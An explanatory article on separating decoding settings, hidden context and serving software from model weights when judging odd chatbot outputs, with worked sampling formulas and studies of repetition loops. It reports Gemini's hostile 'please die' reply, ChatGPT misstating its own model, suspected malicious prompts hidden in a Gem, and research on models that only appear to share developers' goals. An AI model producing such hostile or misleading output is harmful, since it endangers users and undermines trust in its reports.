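# Separating Decoding Settings from Model Dispositions When Attributing Strange AI Behaviour

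## From model weights to a published output

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. Occasionally one produces an insult, a claim to be alive or gibberish, and a screenshot of the exchange spreads online, usually with a caption about what the model is "really like".

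A strange reply may come from the model itself, but other parts of the system also shape it. Hidden instructions come before the user's question, a sampling rule picks the words, and a company's software displays the result. Attribution means finding out which of these parts produced the behaviour. This matters because the remedies differ. A company can rewrite a bad instruction in an afternoon, but a fault in the model may need new training and may appear in every product that uses the model.

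### The path of a request

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the company's software first puts a system prompt in front of it. This is a set of instructions that a company, a developer or a user has placed before the conversation, and the reader of the answer often never sees it. The software then adds the earlier messages and splits the text into tokens, the units that a model processes, which are often a word or part of one. The screen shows separate turns, but Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens*, course material from a company that hosts open models, explains that the software joins all the messages into a single prompt before the model gets them. Special tokens mark who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns that if the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A developer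 can also write the first words of the reply and have the model continue from there.

The same guide gives an example of how cropping out the system prompt can mislead readers. The system prompt tells the model to talk like a pirate, a user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, and the model's answer is full of "me hearties". Someone who saw only the question and the answer would conclude that the model is inclined to talk like a pirate.

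Commercial chatbots work with far more hidden text than that. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps begin every conversation with a system prompt. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off; other chats use unpublished versions. The published text also omits the descriptions of the tools the model can call, as the software developer Willison (2026) points out in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. The published prompt in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) begins by giving the model's name, so even a chatbot's answer to "which model are you?" may come from the context.

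Saved notes about the user also shape the output. In autumn 2026, people told ChatGPT that they were about to delete the app and posted its farewells; one repost on X passed 14 million views. The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026) reports that the chatbot built those farewells from what it had stored about each user, including dates and small shared habits. Strangers who read a tender farewell online cannot see the notes that went into it.

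The context also depends on how a user reaches the model. Anthropic's updates to its app prompts do not apply to its API, the interface through which other companies' programs call the model. Developers can also use a console, a web page where they set the system prompt and other options and talk to a model directly. A reply in the forum thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* describes the playground in AI Studio, Google's console, as a place for developers to test models quickly. The same model can behave differently in an app and in a console, and a cropped picture may not show which one the reply came from.

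The model's weights, usually billions of numbers learned in training, then turn the token sequence into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and a sampling rule picks one token. Decoding settings control that rule. For example, temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less likely, and top-p excludes the least likely ones. A screenshot shows only the chosen tokens, so a reader can't tell whether the model would pick a given word 95 times in 100 or once in ten thousand.

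The chosen token joins the sequence, and the computation repeats until the reply ends. An unlikely word chosen by chance early in a reply can therefore affect everything after it, because the model continues from that word as it would from any other.

The serving stack, meaning the hardware and software that run the weights and deliver the answer, also affects the output. It routes requests to one model or another, reuses stored computations, sets the numerical precision and may filter the result. (The complaint in the AI Studio thread was that finished responses had begun to vanish from the screen.) Routing alone can make an attribution wrong. In September 2026 a clip circulated in which ChatGPT's voice mode named GPT-6 as its underlying model, then insisted that "seventeen" has three e's. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, reported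 that an OpenAI employee later corrected the claim about the model. Voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can hand questions to stronger models but had not done so here, so the clip was not evidence about GPT-6.

Finally, a person decides what to post. That person may have tried once or fifty times, and may have worked to get the result. Willison describes a popular "screenshot attack" in which users force a chatbot to answer a contested question with a bare yes or no. Cropping a screenshot also removes the earlier conversation. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, the AI writer Steven Adler (2025) examines more than a million words of one man's conversations with ChatGPT, which over nearly a month had encouraged the man's belief that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler could follow how this happened because he had the whole transcript.

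### Why "the model did X" is an incomplete claim

A published reply is one draw from a probability distribution:

P(output | weights, context, decoding settings, serving stack)

The bar means "given". "The model did X" specifies the weights but omits the other three conditions, much as "the car took sixty metres to stop" omits the speed and the road.

Because the loop picks one token at a time, the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which shrinks fast as the reply gets longer. If each token in a 300-token answer had a 90 per cent chance, the exact answer had a chance of about 2 in 100 trillion. Nearly every long reply is this improbable, so the improbability of an exact text means very little. The probability of a *kind* of reply, such as a refusal or a threat, is more useful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model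 Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability of a query x, defined as the share of many outputs sampled from x that show the behaviour B.

p(x) = P(output shows B | query x)

A disposition is a tendency of the weights to produce a kind of behaviour at some rate over a stated range of prompts and settings. Researchers can measure it by fixing the settings and averaging p(x) over the prompts in that range.

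A claim about a model's disposition has to specify the range of prompts it covers. If a model makes threats half the time on one odd sort of prompt and never otherwise, a test set in which 1 prompt in 100 is of that sort gives a rate of 0.5 per cent, while a set with 10 in 100 gives 5 per cent from the same weights. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) criticise existing tests for often reducing a tendency to one score that changes with the mix of situations. They instead place a model on a scale for each tendency, such as risk aversion, and mark for each task the band of that scale in which a model should succeed. The positions they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, which is decent evidence that models have tendencies worth measuring.

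Philosophers have had the same trouble with dispositions such as fragility. Calling a glass fragile is a claim about what it would do if struck, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) separates loose words like "fragile" from dispositions that name both the trigger and the response. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, discusses a proposal by Manley and Wasserman that ties a disposition to the response occurring in a "suitable proportion" of trigger cases, which is close to a rate. The encyclopedia also describes two ways to misjudge a disposition. Packing material can mask a glass's fragility by keeping it from breaking. A sturdy dish can appear fragile if, whenever it is struck, someone who hates the sound runs over and tears it up.

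A system prompt can mimic a disposition, as when it tells a model to talk like a pirate, or mask one. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 told the model to avoid writing actions between asterisks, and the prompt for Opus 4.7 dropped that line. Willison presumes this was because the newer model no longer had the habit. If he is right, the line had been masking a tendency of the older weights.

*EigenBench* (2025), a test of value alignment, shows how much the context can contribute. It combined five models with five personas, including a neutral one and a "corporate" one. The persona prompt explained 79 per cent of the variance in the scores, but the model still explained 21 per cent. Blander personas would presumably have given the models a larger share, so these percentages are not fixed.

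Asking a model about itself is an unreliable way to identify its dispositions. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) bases its conclusion on questionnaires and behavioural tasks given to dozens of models. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found that models often endorse thinking before acting and then recommend impulsive actions to users. Even observed behaviour is limited evidence. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that outputs under sampled conditions do not uniquely identify the disposition behind them.

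### Can produce, tends to produce, produces in ordinary use

People who share a strange output tend to slide between three claims:

1. The model *can* produce this.
2. The model *tends* to produce this.
3. The model produces this *in ordinary use*.

One genuine output is enough to show that a model can produce a behaviour, provided that records tie the output to the weights in question. This finding is not very informative by itself, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model can in principle produce any text unless the settings exclude low-probability tokens. The finding is more interesting when the model needed little help to produce the output.

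It is very hard to show that a model cannot produce a given behaviour. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* took harmful requests that a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, had not complied with in any of 100 tries, and sorted them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000 tries. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 tries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in the first 100.

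*PropensityBench* distinguishes what a model can do from what it would do. A claim that a model tends to do something is a claim about a rate, and estimating that rate takes many prompts and repeated samples under fixed settings. Taubenfeld and colleagues, for example, wrote scenarios in which a user asks for advice and has two courses of action open, kept 2,262 after human checks, and put them to 25 models. To compare a model's distribution of advice with people's, they sampled 20 replies per scenario at temperature 1.0 and counted how often the model recommended, say, the empathetic action over the detached one. A screenshot shows only one sample from one prompt, and the person who posted it chose it because it was odd.

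A claim about "ordinary use" also requires knowing how often the triggering contexts come up. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about work at the research group Transluce, gives two ways to find out: measure behaviour on real user data, or build realistic simulated users. Test prompts are an unreliable substitute. According to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, fixed sets of handwritten prompts miss rare failures, while automated search finds prompts that break a model but are unlikely to come from real users.

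A strong tendency can be absent from ordinary use because nobody sends the prompt. A weak one can be a regular event. Jones and colleagues write the chance of at least one bad output in n queries as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where each p is the elicitation probability of one query. If every p is 1 in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries will probably come up clean, at 99 chances in 100. A million queries should produce about ten cases.

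### Sampling noise or evidence about the weights

One view is that rare outputs are sampling noise, and some cases fit it very well. In the forum thread *Weird characters in results when temperature is above 1.0*, a user posted a screenshot of garbled text and got advice to lower the temperature. Nobody suggested that the model was disposed to produce such text. When Gemini told a user "please die", Google called such replies "nonsensical", according to Intelligence Insights. A better argument for this view is that a model trained on human writing has also learned hostile sentences and gives them some small probability in almost any context. Across billions of draws, a few must come up, and people post those.

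On the opposing view, every sampled token got its score from the weights, however low, so random sampling doesn't explain why the token was available. People who hold this view look for rare outputs. *Model diff amplification*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, treats the Gemini reply as an example of rare, undesired behaviour that developers should find before release. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, explains in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* that it studies how to estimate tiny output probabilities because worst-case behaviour may be that rare, including the behaviour of a model that only appears to share its developers' goals. Jones and colleagues show that the risk from rare outputs is somewhat predictable. They used 900 sampled queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the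 true figure.

Noise is a poor general explanation of what models write. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that repeated samples from one model agreed more than 91 per cent of the time on average, even on dilemmas that split human raters evenly, although the models had been told to commit to one action. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that chat-trained models collapse to a single answer, and that changing the temperature, top-p or the prompt did not fix this. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that many models asked to invent a character repeatedly use the name "Elara Voss", a quirk that users struggle to notice because they see one reply at a time. But these findings are about what models do most of the time. A defender of the noise view can accept all of them and still argue that a model's disposition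 is its usual reply, not a one-in-a-million one.

The view that every output is evidence about the weights also has a gap, because decoding settings can inflate the probability that the weights assign to an output in a given context. If any fluent model would produce the same hostile sentence at the same rate under the same settings, the sentence is evidence about fluent models in general and hardly any about this one. A screenshot never shows how often the same prompt, under the same settings, produces the same kind of reply from this model and from similar ones. Measuring those rates could settle much of the disagreement between the two sides.

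## How temperature and top-p choose the words

Decoding settings can make a strange reply more likely, but only in ways that follow from a few short formulas. At every step, the weights determine a score for each token, then the software applies these formulas and picks a token.

### From scores to probabilities

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write softmax with a temperature T as

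pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

where uᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. The software divides every score by T, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to each result, and divides each of those numbers by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a toy vocabulary has four tokens with scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 148.4, 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which gives probabilities of about 86, 12, 1.6 and 0.6 per cent. Temperature 2 halves the scores to 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become about 63, 23, 8.5 and 5.2 per cent. The ranking stays the same, but the last token is about nine times as likely as it was at temperature 1.

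The odds between any two tokens are exp((uᵢ − uⱼ) / T), so doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds. Here the first token's lead over the last falls from 148 to 1 to about 12 to 1. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Nobody can divide by zero, so software normally treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to take the top-scoring token every time, which is greedy decoding. (Very low temperatures have their own typical failure, repetition.)

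### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

Real vocabularies are much bigger than this. Llama-3.1, an open model from Meta, has about 128,000 tokens, and most of them would be absurd in any given place. Each absurd token has a tiny probability, but there are so many that together they come up fairly often. Holtzman and colleagues call these tokens the "unreliable tail". They gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, a news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and sampled a continuation from the full distribution. The continuation soon included the sentence "They say, 'Lunch, marge.'"

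The usual remedy is truncation, which means discarding the unlikely tokens before the draw. Three common rules work as follows:

- Top-k keeps the k tokens with the highest scores.
- Top-p ranks the tokens by probability and adds them up from the top, stopping as soon as the total reaches p. It keeps the tokens it has counted.
- Min-p multiplies the likeliest token's probability by a base value, such as 0.1, and keeps every token whose probability is at least that large: pᵢ ≥ p_base × p_max.

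In each case, the software then sets the other tokens' probabilities to zero, divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again, and draws a token at random according to them.

In the toy example at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.95 keeps two tokens, since the probabilities of the top two add up to 98 per cent. At temperature 2, the top three add up to only 94.8 per cent, so top-p keeps all four. A min-p of 0.1 keeps two tokens at temperature 1, where the threshold is 8.6 per cent, and three at temperature 2, where it is 6.3 per cent. A top-k of 2 keeps two tokens at both temperatures.

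Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p because no single k suits every context. Some phrases have dozens of reasonable next words, and others have only one. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p because top-p admits too many words at high temperature. In one of their examples, a sentence about rainbows ends with "the refraction, reflection, and dispersion of", and the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3 per cent. At temperature 3 that falls to 34.4 per cent. Min-p then keeps only "light" and "sunlight", while top-p also admits "water" and "moisture". The evidence that people prefer min-p's writing is weaker than it first appeared, because *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) found that the original analysis had left out a third of the human ratings.

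*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) offers a theory of why truncation helps. A model's probabilities contain errors, so a token can get a small positive probability even where it could never come next in real text. They proved that dropping every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that each remaining token has a true probability above zero.

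### The order of the steps

Top-p and min-p work on probabilities, and temperature changes probabilities. The result therefore depends on which step comes first. This is the toy example at temperature 2 with top-p of 0.95, worked both ways:

| Score | Temperature 2 alone | Temperature first, then top-p | Top-p first, then temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.1% | 63.1% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 23.2% | 23.2% | 26.9% |
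| 1 | 8.5% | 8.5% | 0 |
| 0 | 5.2% | 5.2% | 0 |

Both columns on the right fit the description "temperature 2, top-p 0.95", but in one the two worst tokens can never be chosen, while in the other there is about a 14% chance of choosing one of those two tokens.

Popular software for running open models differs in whether it applies temperature before or after truncation, such as top-p. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* that the Hugging Face library, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first by default, while llama.cpp truncates first. *Sampling args in llama-server*, a guide to llama.cpp's server, lists a default sequence of nine steps, with temperature last.

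*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that swapping the order of top-p and top-k can change the result, because each cut rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens. At temperature 2 in the toy example, applying a top-p of 0.7 first keeps two tokens, and a top-k of 2 then removes nothing. If top-k goes first, the top token's share rises to 73 per cent, which exceeds 0.7, so top-p keeps only that token.

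The order in which temperature and truncation are applied doesn't matter much at ordinary temperatures. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, puts typical defaults between 0.6 and 1.0. Swapping the order at 0.7 and 1.0 changed the tested models' accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. The difference becomes large at higher temperatures. Roush and colleagues found that, with temperature applied first, the median number of tokens kept by a top-p of 0.9 rose from 2 at temperature 1 to about 90,000 at temperature 2.

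### Why high temperature produces nonsense

A small risk at each token adds up over a long reply. If each pick has a 0.1 per cent chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad pick in 500 tokens is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or 39 per cent. Raise the risk per token to 1 per cent and the figure is over 99 per cent. The calculation covers only the first mistake, and Holtzman and colleagues argue that a model which has sampled too many unlikely tokens struggles to get back to normal text.

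La Rosa had thirteen open models answer questions at temperatures 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 with no truncation. Between 0.7 and 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, and the other seven lost at most 10. Among the six, the share of replies that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of wrong answers did not rise. La Rosa then had another model label a sample of the outputs without telling it the temperature. Among the Llama-3.1 outputs that had hit the limit, it labelled every one from temperature 1.3 degenerate and every one from 0.7 coherent but cut off.

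Roush and colleagues tested the cause more directly. They chose the candidate tokens at temperature 1 and only then applied the high temperature, so it could change the odds among the candidates but couldn't add new ones. With min-p and two similar rules, the writing kept its usual score of a little over 4 out of 10 up to temperature 3. When temperature was applied first, as is normal, it scored barely above 1. Top-p recovered only in part, because even at temperature 1 it sometimes admits very unlikely tokens. So most of the damage seems to come from letting in the wrong tokens, and flattening the odds among reasonable ones does little harm.

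The weights still affect how well a model tolerates high temperatures. Hermes-3 shares its base model with Llama-3.1-8B and differs only in its later training, yet it lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro where Llama lost 38. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), which used simulated shoppers to estimate demand for nappies, the model gave nonsensical answers only above a temperature of 1.8. But La Rosa found that models that held up at 1.3 also collapsed at higher temperatures, so gibberish at a very high temperature is weak evidence of anything peculiar to a model's weights.

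### Whether sampling can create a behaviour

High temperature can produce incoherent text almost by itself, but it is much less likely to produce a long, coherent, hostile passage, because that requires many suitable tokens in a row.

Suppose such a passage has sixty tokens and each is an accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The chance of all sixty is 1 in 10¹⁸⁰, so the passage would effectively never occur. If instead only the first token is unlikely, at 1 in 10,000, and each of the other 59 then has a 90 per cent chance, the exact passage has a chance of about 1 in 5 million. The chance of *some* hostile passage is close to 1 in 10,000, since most of the alternative continuations would also be hostile. On this account, the passage begins with an unlikely sample and continues because the model's weights make hostile text likely after that first token.

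Raising the temperature can push a reply on to an unusual branch, but it also makes the reply less likely to stay coherent afterwards. In the toy vocabulary, going from 1 to 2 makes the rarest token nine times as likely. The same setting applies to every later token, so the chance of drawing the top token sixty times in a row falls from about 1 in 7,500 to about 1 in a trillion. Real prose doesn't need the top token every time, because the second-best word is often fine. Even so, a temperature that makes rare branches common will tend to garble the sentences that follow, unless a tight truncation rule prevents it.

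Some direct evidence supports branching. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that a single "forking token" can change everything after it, and tests the idea on GPT-3.5 with seven sets of tasks. Many of the sequences had such points, and some of the forking tokens were as trivial as a space. *Forking Fast* (2026) describes the same pattern. The researchers take an answer the model produced by greedy decoding, resample the rest of the text from successive positions, and record the distribution of final outcomes. The distribution barely changes over long stretches, then shifts sharply, sometimes after one token. These experiments used test questions, so they support branching as a general mechanism but can't show how often it leads to hostile text.

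Branching has larger consequences when a model can act. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer-support agent, a program that lets a model look up accounts and issue refunds. Given the same complaint, one run might ask a clarifying question and another might recommend escalating the case. Whether a model refuses a request may also depend on an early token, so the settings could change that outcome without making the text less fluent.

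The branch argument doesn't prove that a model has a hostile disposition, though. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) notes that softmax gives every token some probability. The fact that a model can produce a hostile token therefore doesn't show that it tends to. Fluency after the branch adds little evidence, because any fluent model can finish an insult once it has begun one. To distinguish one model from another, we would need to know how readily each takes the branch in a given context, which a single output can't reveal.

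Knowing the settings makes a single output more informative, because truncation sets some probabilities to zero. If a reply came from a system running min-p of 0.1 at temperature 1, every token in it had at least a tenth of the probability of the most likely token at that step, which rules out the most extreme sampling accidents. An investigator could infer much less from the same reply if the system had used temperature 2 with no truncation.

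### Gemini's "please die" message

In November 2024 a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini for homework about the problems facing older adults. Vice reported that the last prompt was a true-or-false question about grandparents who head households with children. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* quotes the sixty-word reply, which begins "This is for you, human", calls the reader "a burden on society" and "a stain on the universe", and ends "Please die. Please."

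Google told CBS News that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses" and that the reply was an example. It said the reply had broken its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. In a second statement, a spokesperson told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that this appeared to be "an isolated incident, specific to this conversation". Google was preventing the chat from being continued or shared further while it investigated.

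"Non-sensical" is a poor description of the text. The message has correct grammar, one addressee throughout and five insults built on the same "You are a" pattern, whereas nonsense from bad sampling looks like the unicorn story. An unlikely opening followed by likely words could plausibly account for the message, but a run of sixty unlucky tokens could not. The repeated pattern would have made each new insult easier to predict. This is an inference from the text, since Google did not release the token probabilities.

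Later continuations of the chat fit the branch account. Other people could continue it because the student's sister had posted a link. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, reported that when one of them answered "But I don't want to", Gemini produced several hostile drafts, including one that said it would be best for everyone if the user died. These drafts are weak evidence about how the first message arose, because the context already contained it, but they do show what the weights produced once the conversation was on that branch.

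Another user gave more relevant evidence about the rate, reporting that the hostile replies came up "pretty often if you have 1 trailing space" and that waiting a little or switching accounts seemed to fix the problem. If this refers to regenerating the original answer, the message was not a one-in-a-billion draw, and a stray space in the prompt had a large effect. But the report gives no counts, and the improvement after a wait could also have come from a change Google made.

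The model's full context is also unknown. Niusha Shafiabady, a computational intelligence researcher, told Information Age that Gemini had produced content based on the conversation's negative theme. On that view, the homework itself made the reply more likely. Others suspected instructions that the shared page did not display. MSPoweruser's *Shocking Google Gemini response tells user to die*, which identified the model as apparently Gemini 1.5 Flash, mentioned a malicious prompt in a Gem (a customised version of Gemini) or text from a Google Docs file as possible sources. The student told CBS News that he had done nothing to provoke the reply, and Google did not answer the network's specific questions about manipulation.

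Google never published the temperature, truncation settings, system prompt or exact model version behind the reply. It also did not say how often the same conversation produced a hostile answer when rerun, or what its investigation found. Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* offered only expert speculation about the cause, from a misread prompt to a failed content filter. Alphabet, Google's parent company, revised the AI risk passage in its next financial filing, but *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classifies that revision as unspecific.

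The missing rerun rate matters most because "isolated incident" could describe two very different situations. Gemini might have had a tiny chance of writing such a message in almost any conversation, and this student was unlucky. Or the chance might have been high in this particular conversation (Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability), and almost nobody else had that conversation. Google could have rerun the original prompt a few hundred times under the same settings, which would probably have shown which was true. Outsiders lost the easiest way to try this when Google disabled the shared chat.

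## Why models fall into repetition

While high temperatures tend to produce gibberish, low temperatures tend to produce loops, in which a model repeats the same words until it reaches a length limit or someone stops it. If the words happen to be insults or expressions of despair, a screenshot of the loop is alarming, and readers may take the repetition as a measure of how strongly the model "means" it. Before drawing that conclusion, we need to know whether loops come from the decoding settings, the weights or both.

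### What greedy decoding did to GPT-2

Holtzman and colleagues use "degeneration" to mean the breakdown of generated text into repetition or incoherence. They had GPT-2 Large write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a real web page, and counted how many ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. With greedy decoding, 74 per cent did, compared with 0.22 per cent when they sampled from the model's full distribution and 0.36 per cent when they sampled with a top-p of 0.95. The rate for human text was 0.28 per cent. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the decoding rule alone caused the difference between greedy decoding and sampling.

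Settings between these extremes produced intermediate rates of looping. With a top-k of 40, under 1 per cent of passages looped, but also lowering the temperature to 0.7 raised this to 9 per cent. With beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable ones, 29 per cent looped. Given the news item about unicorns, beam search produced the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico repeatedly.

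Holtzman and colleagues concluded that maximising likelihood is the wrong aim for open-ended writing. They argue that the search was not at fault for missing better text with an even higher probability, because the model found human text much less predictable than greedy text. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, was 12.4 for the human text and only 1.5 for the greedy text. People regularly use words that are hard to predict, presumably because there is little point in telling readers what they already expect. The researchers also doubted that larger models trained in the same way would solve the problem.

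That conclusion attributes repetition to the decoder, but another of their results suggests a cause in the weights. For the vast majority of phrases they tried, the model assigned the phrase a higher probability each time it recurred in the context.

### How each repeat makes the next more likely

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability a model assigns to its tokens. They trained a model about the size of GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia articles, then fed it sentences repeated up to 100 times in a row. To illustrate, they compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". After a single earlier copy, more than 90 per cent of the tokens in the test sentences became more probable. Further copies raised the probability more, until it levelled off.

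The effect appeared even in strings of random words, but it was stronger for sentences to which the model already assigned a high probability. This helps explain why greedy decoding is so prone to loops, since it produces such sentences. The model had few examples of whole-sentence repetition to learn from, as only about 0.02 per cent of the training text consisted of a sentence immediately repeated. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model had instead learned the shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words last time.

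Whether a loop can end is a separate question. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, write the chance that a loop survives m more copies as a product:

P(m more copies) = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₘ

where each Q is the chance of completing one more copy, given all the copies so far. If every Q is 0.99, the loop has a 37 per cent chance of lasting another 100 copies. Sampling from the full distribution keeps every Q below 1, so there is always some chance of escape.

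Top-p can remove that chance. Suppose top-p is 0.9 and the next token of the loop has a probability of 0.92. That token reaches the threshold by itself, so the software discards all the others and the token's probability becomes 1. If this happens at every token of the repeated phrase, the loop can't end. Chen and Wang call such a loop locked. They repeated test passages up to 200 times in eleven open models. With a top-p of 0.9, 71 to 100 per cent of the passages had locked by the end, depending on the model, while none locked under full sampling.

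A low temperature makes locking easier. If the software applies temperature before truncation, a temperature of 0.7 lowers the probability at which a token can lock from 0.9 to about 0.82. Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p partly to reduce repetition. It makes loops rarer than greedy decoding does, but it can also make a loop permanent once it starts.

But a loop can fill a whole reply without locking. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for structured output such as tables and lists, 360 times per setting with a limit of 3,000 tokens. At the developer's recommended settings, which include a temperature of 0.6, 59 outputs looped until they hit the limit. When they removed truncation but kept the temperature, 53 still did, although none of these could have locked. At temperature 1 without truncation, 24 did. For this model, the low temperature caused much more of the looping than truncation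 did.

Decoding software can also counter loops with a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. If the penalty is fixed, a loop can still lock in, but only when the repeated tokens have a higher probability than they would otherwise need. A penalty that keeps growing with each copy eventually lets the model leave the loop. DRY, a popular penalty in software for running models at home, grows with the length of the repeated text but resets after line breaks, colons and quotation marks, so it can miss loops made of short lines. Chen and Wang added a term based on the number of copies rather than their length. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 150 looped until they reached the length limit with DRY alone, and none did with the added term.

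A decoder can therefore stop nearly all endless loops without changing the weights, but this may harm other outputs. DRY lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on two sets of maths problems, because a correct derivation often has to reuse the same expression. The counting term alone avoided that loss, but one of the 1,800 outputs still looped to the limit.

### Reasoning models on competition maths

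Loops became less common as models grew and their training data improved, then returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0), for a total of 7,200 responses per model.

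Pipis and colleagues counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive words or word pieces) at least 20 times. When they relaxed the definition to a 10-gram appearing 10 times, QwQ-32B's looping rate under greedy decoding rose from 4 to 49 per cent. They read a selection of the extra cases across models and found that nearly all were harmless repetition, such as a formula the model kept reusing.

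Every model looped at low temperatures, and looping fell as the temperature rose. Under greedy decoding, larger models in a family looped less. Three versions of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76, 49 and 37 per cent of responses, from smallest to largest. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent, while QwQ-32B, the "teacher" model whose written reasoning it was trained on, looped in 4 per cent. Both models ran on the same problems under greedy decoding, so the 26-point difference comes from the weights.

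Most models also looped more on harder problems. For each model and exam, the researchers compared the five problems with the highest accuracy at temperature 0.8 with the five with the lowest. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 per cent of its greedy responses to the hard problems and 13 per cent of those to the easy ones. Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on the easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then got stuck repeating a line such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

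Another of their tests separates the effect of the weights from that of the text written so far. Pipis and colleagues cut off one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's greedy responses just before its final loop and had both the student and its teacher continue from that point. In five greedy attempts each (greedy decoding can still vary a little between runs), the student looped every time and the teacher never did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for insights that would advance the solution. GPT-5 found such insights in 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's. At temperature 1, the student's count rose to 8. The test used only one maths problem, but both models had the same context and settings, which is the kind of comparison an attribution needs.

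### Why going in circles can be the likeliest step

Pipis and colleagues explain this kind of loop with a short result, Proposition 3.1. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step 70 per cent of the time and restates a known fact the other 30 per cent. Suppose also that there are n equally common types of problem, each with a different correct step, and that the student can't tell the types apart. It must then use the same probabilities for all of them. If p is the teacher's chance of restating, the probabilities that best fit the training data are

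P(restate) = p and P(each possible next step) = (1 − p) / n

With two types of problem, the model gives each next step a probability of 35 per cent and restating 30 per cent, so greedy decoding moves on. With three types, each next step gets about 23 per cent, so restating is the most likely single action and greedy decoding picks it. The probabilities are then the same as before, so the model restates again. Moving on still has a total probability of 70 per cent, but this is split between three steps, so greedy decoding never picks any of them.

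Raising the temperature can stop the model from repeating itself. With five types of problem, each next step gets 14 per cent. At temperature 0.2 the student restates about 90 per cent of the time, so if each decision is independent, it has a 35 per cent chance of restating ten times in a row. At temperature 1 that chance falls to about 6 in a million, but the student still takes the correct step only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the teacher. The higher temperature hides the learning error without correcting it, because the response no longer looks stuck.

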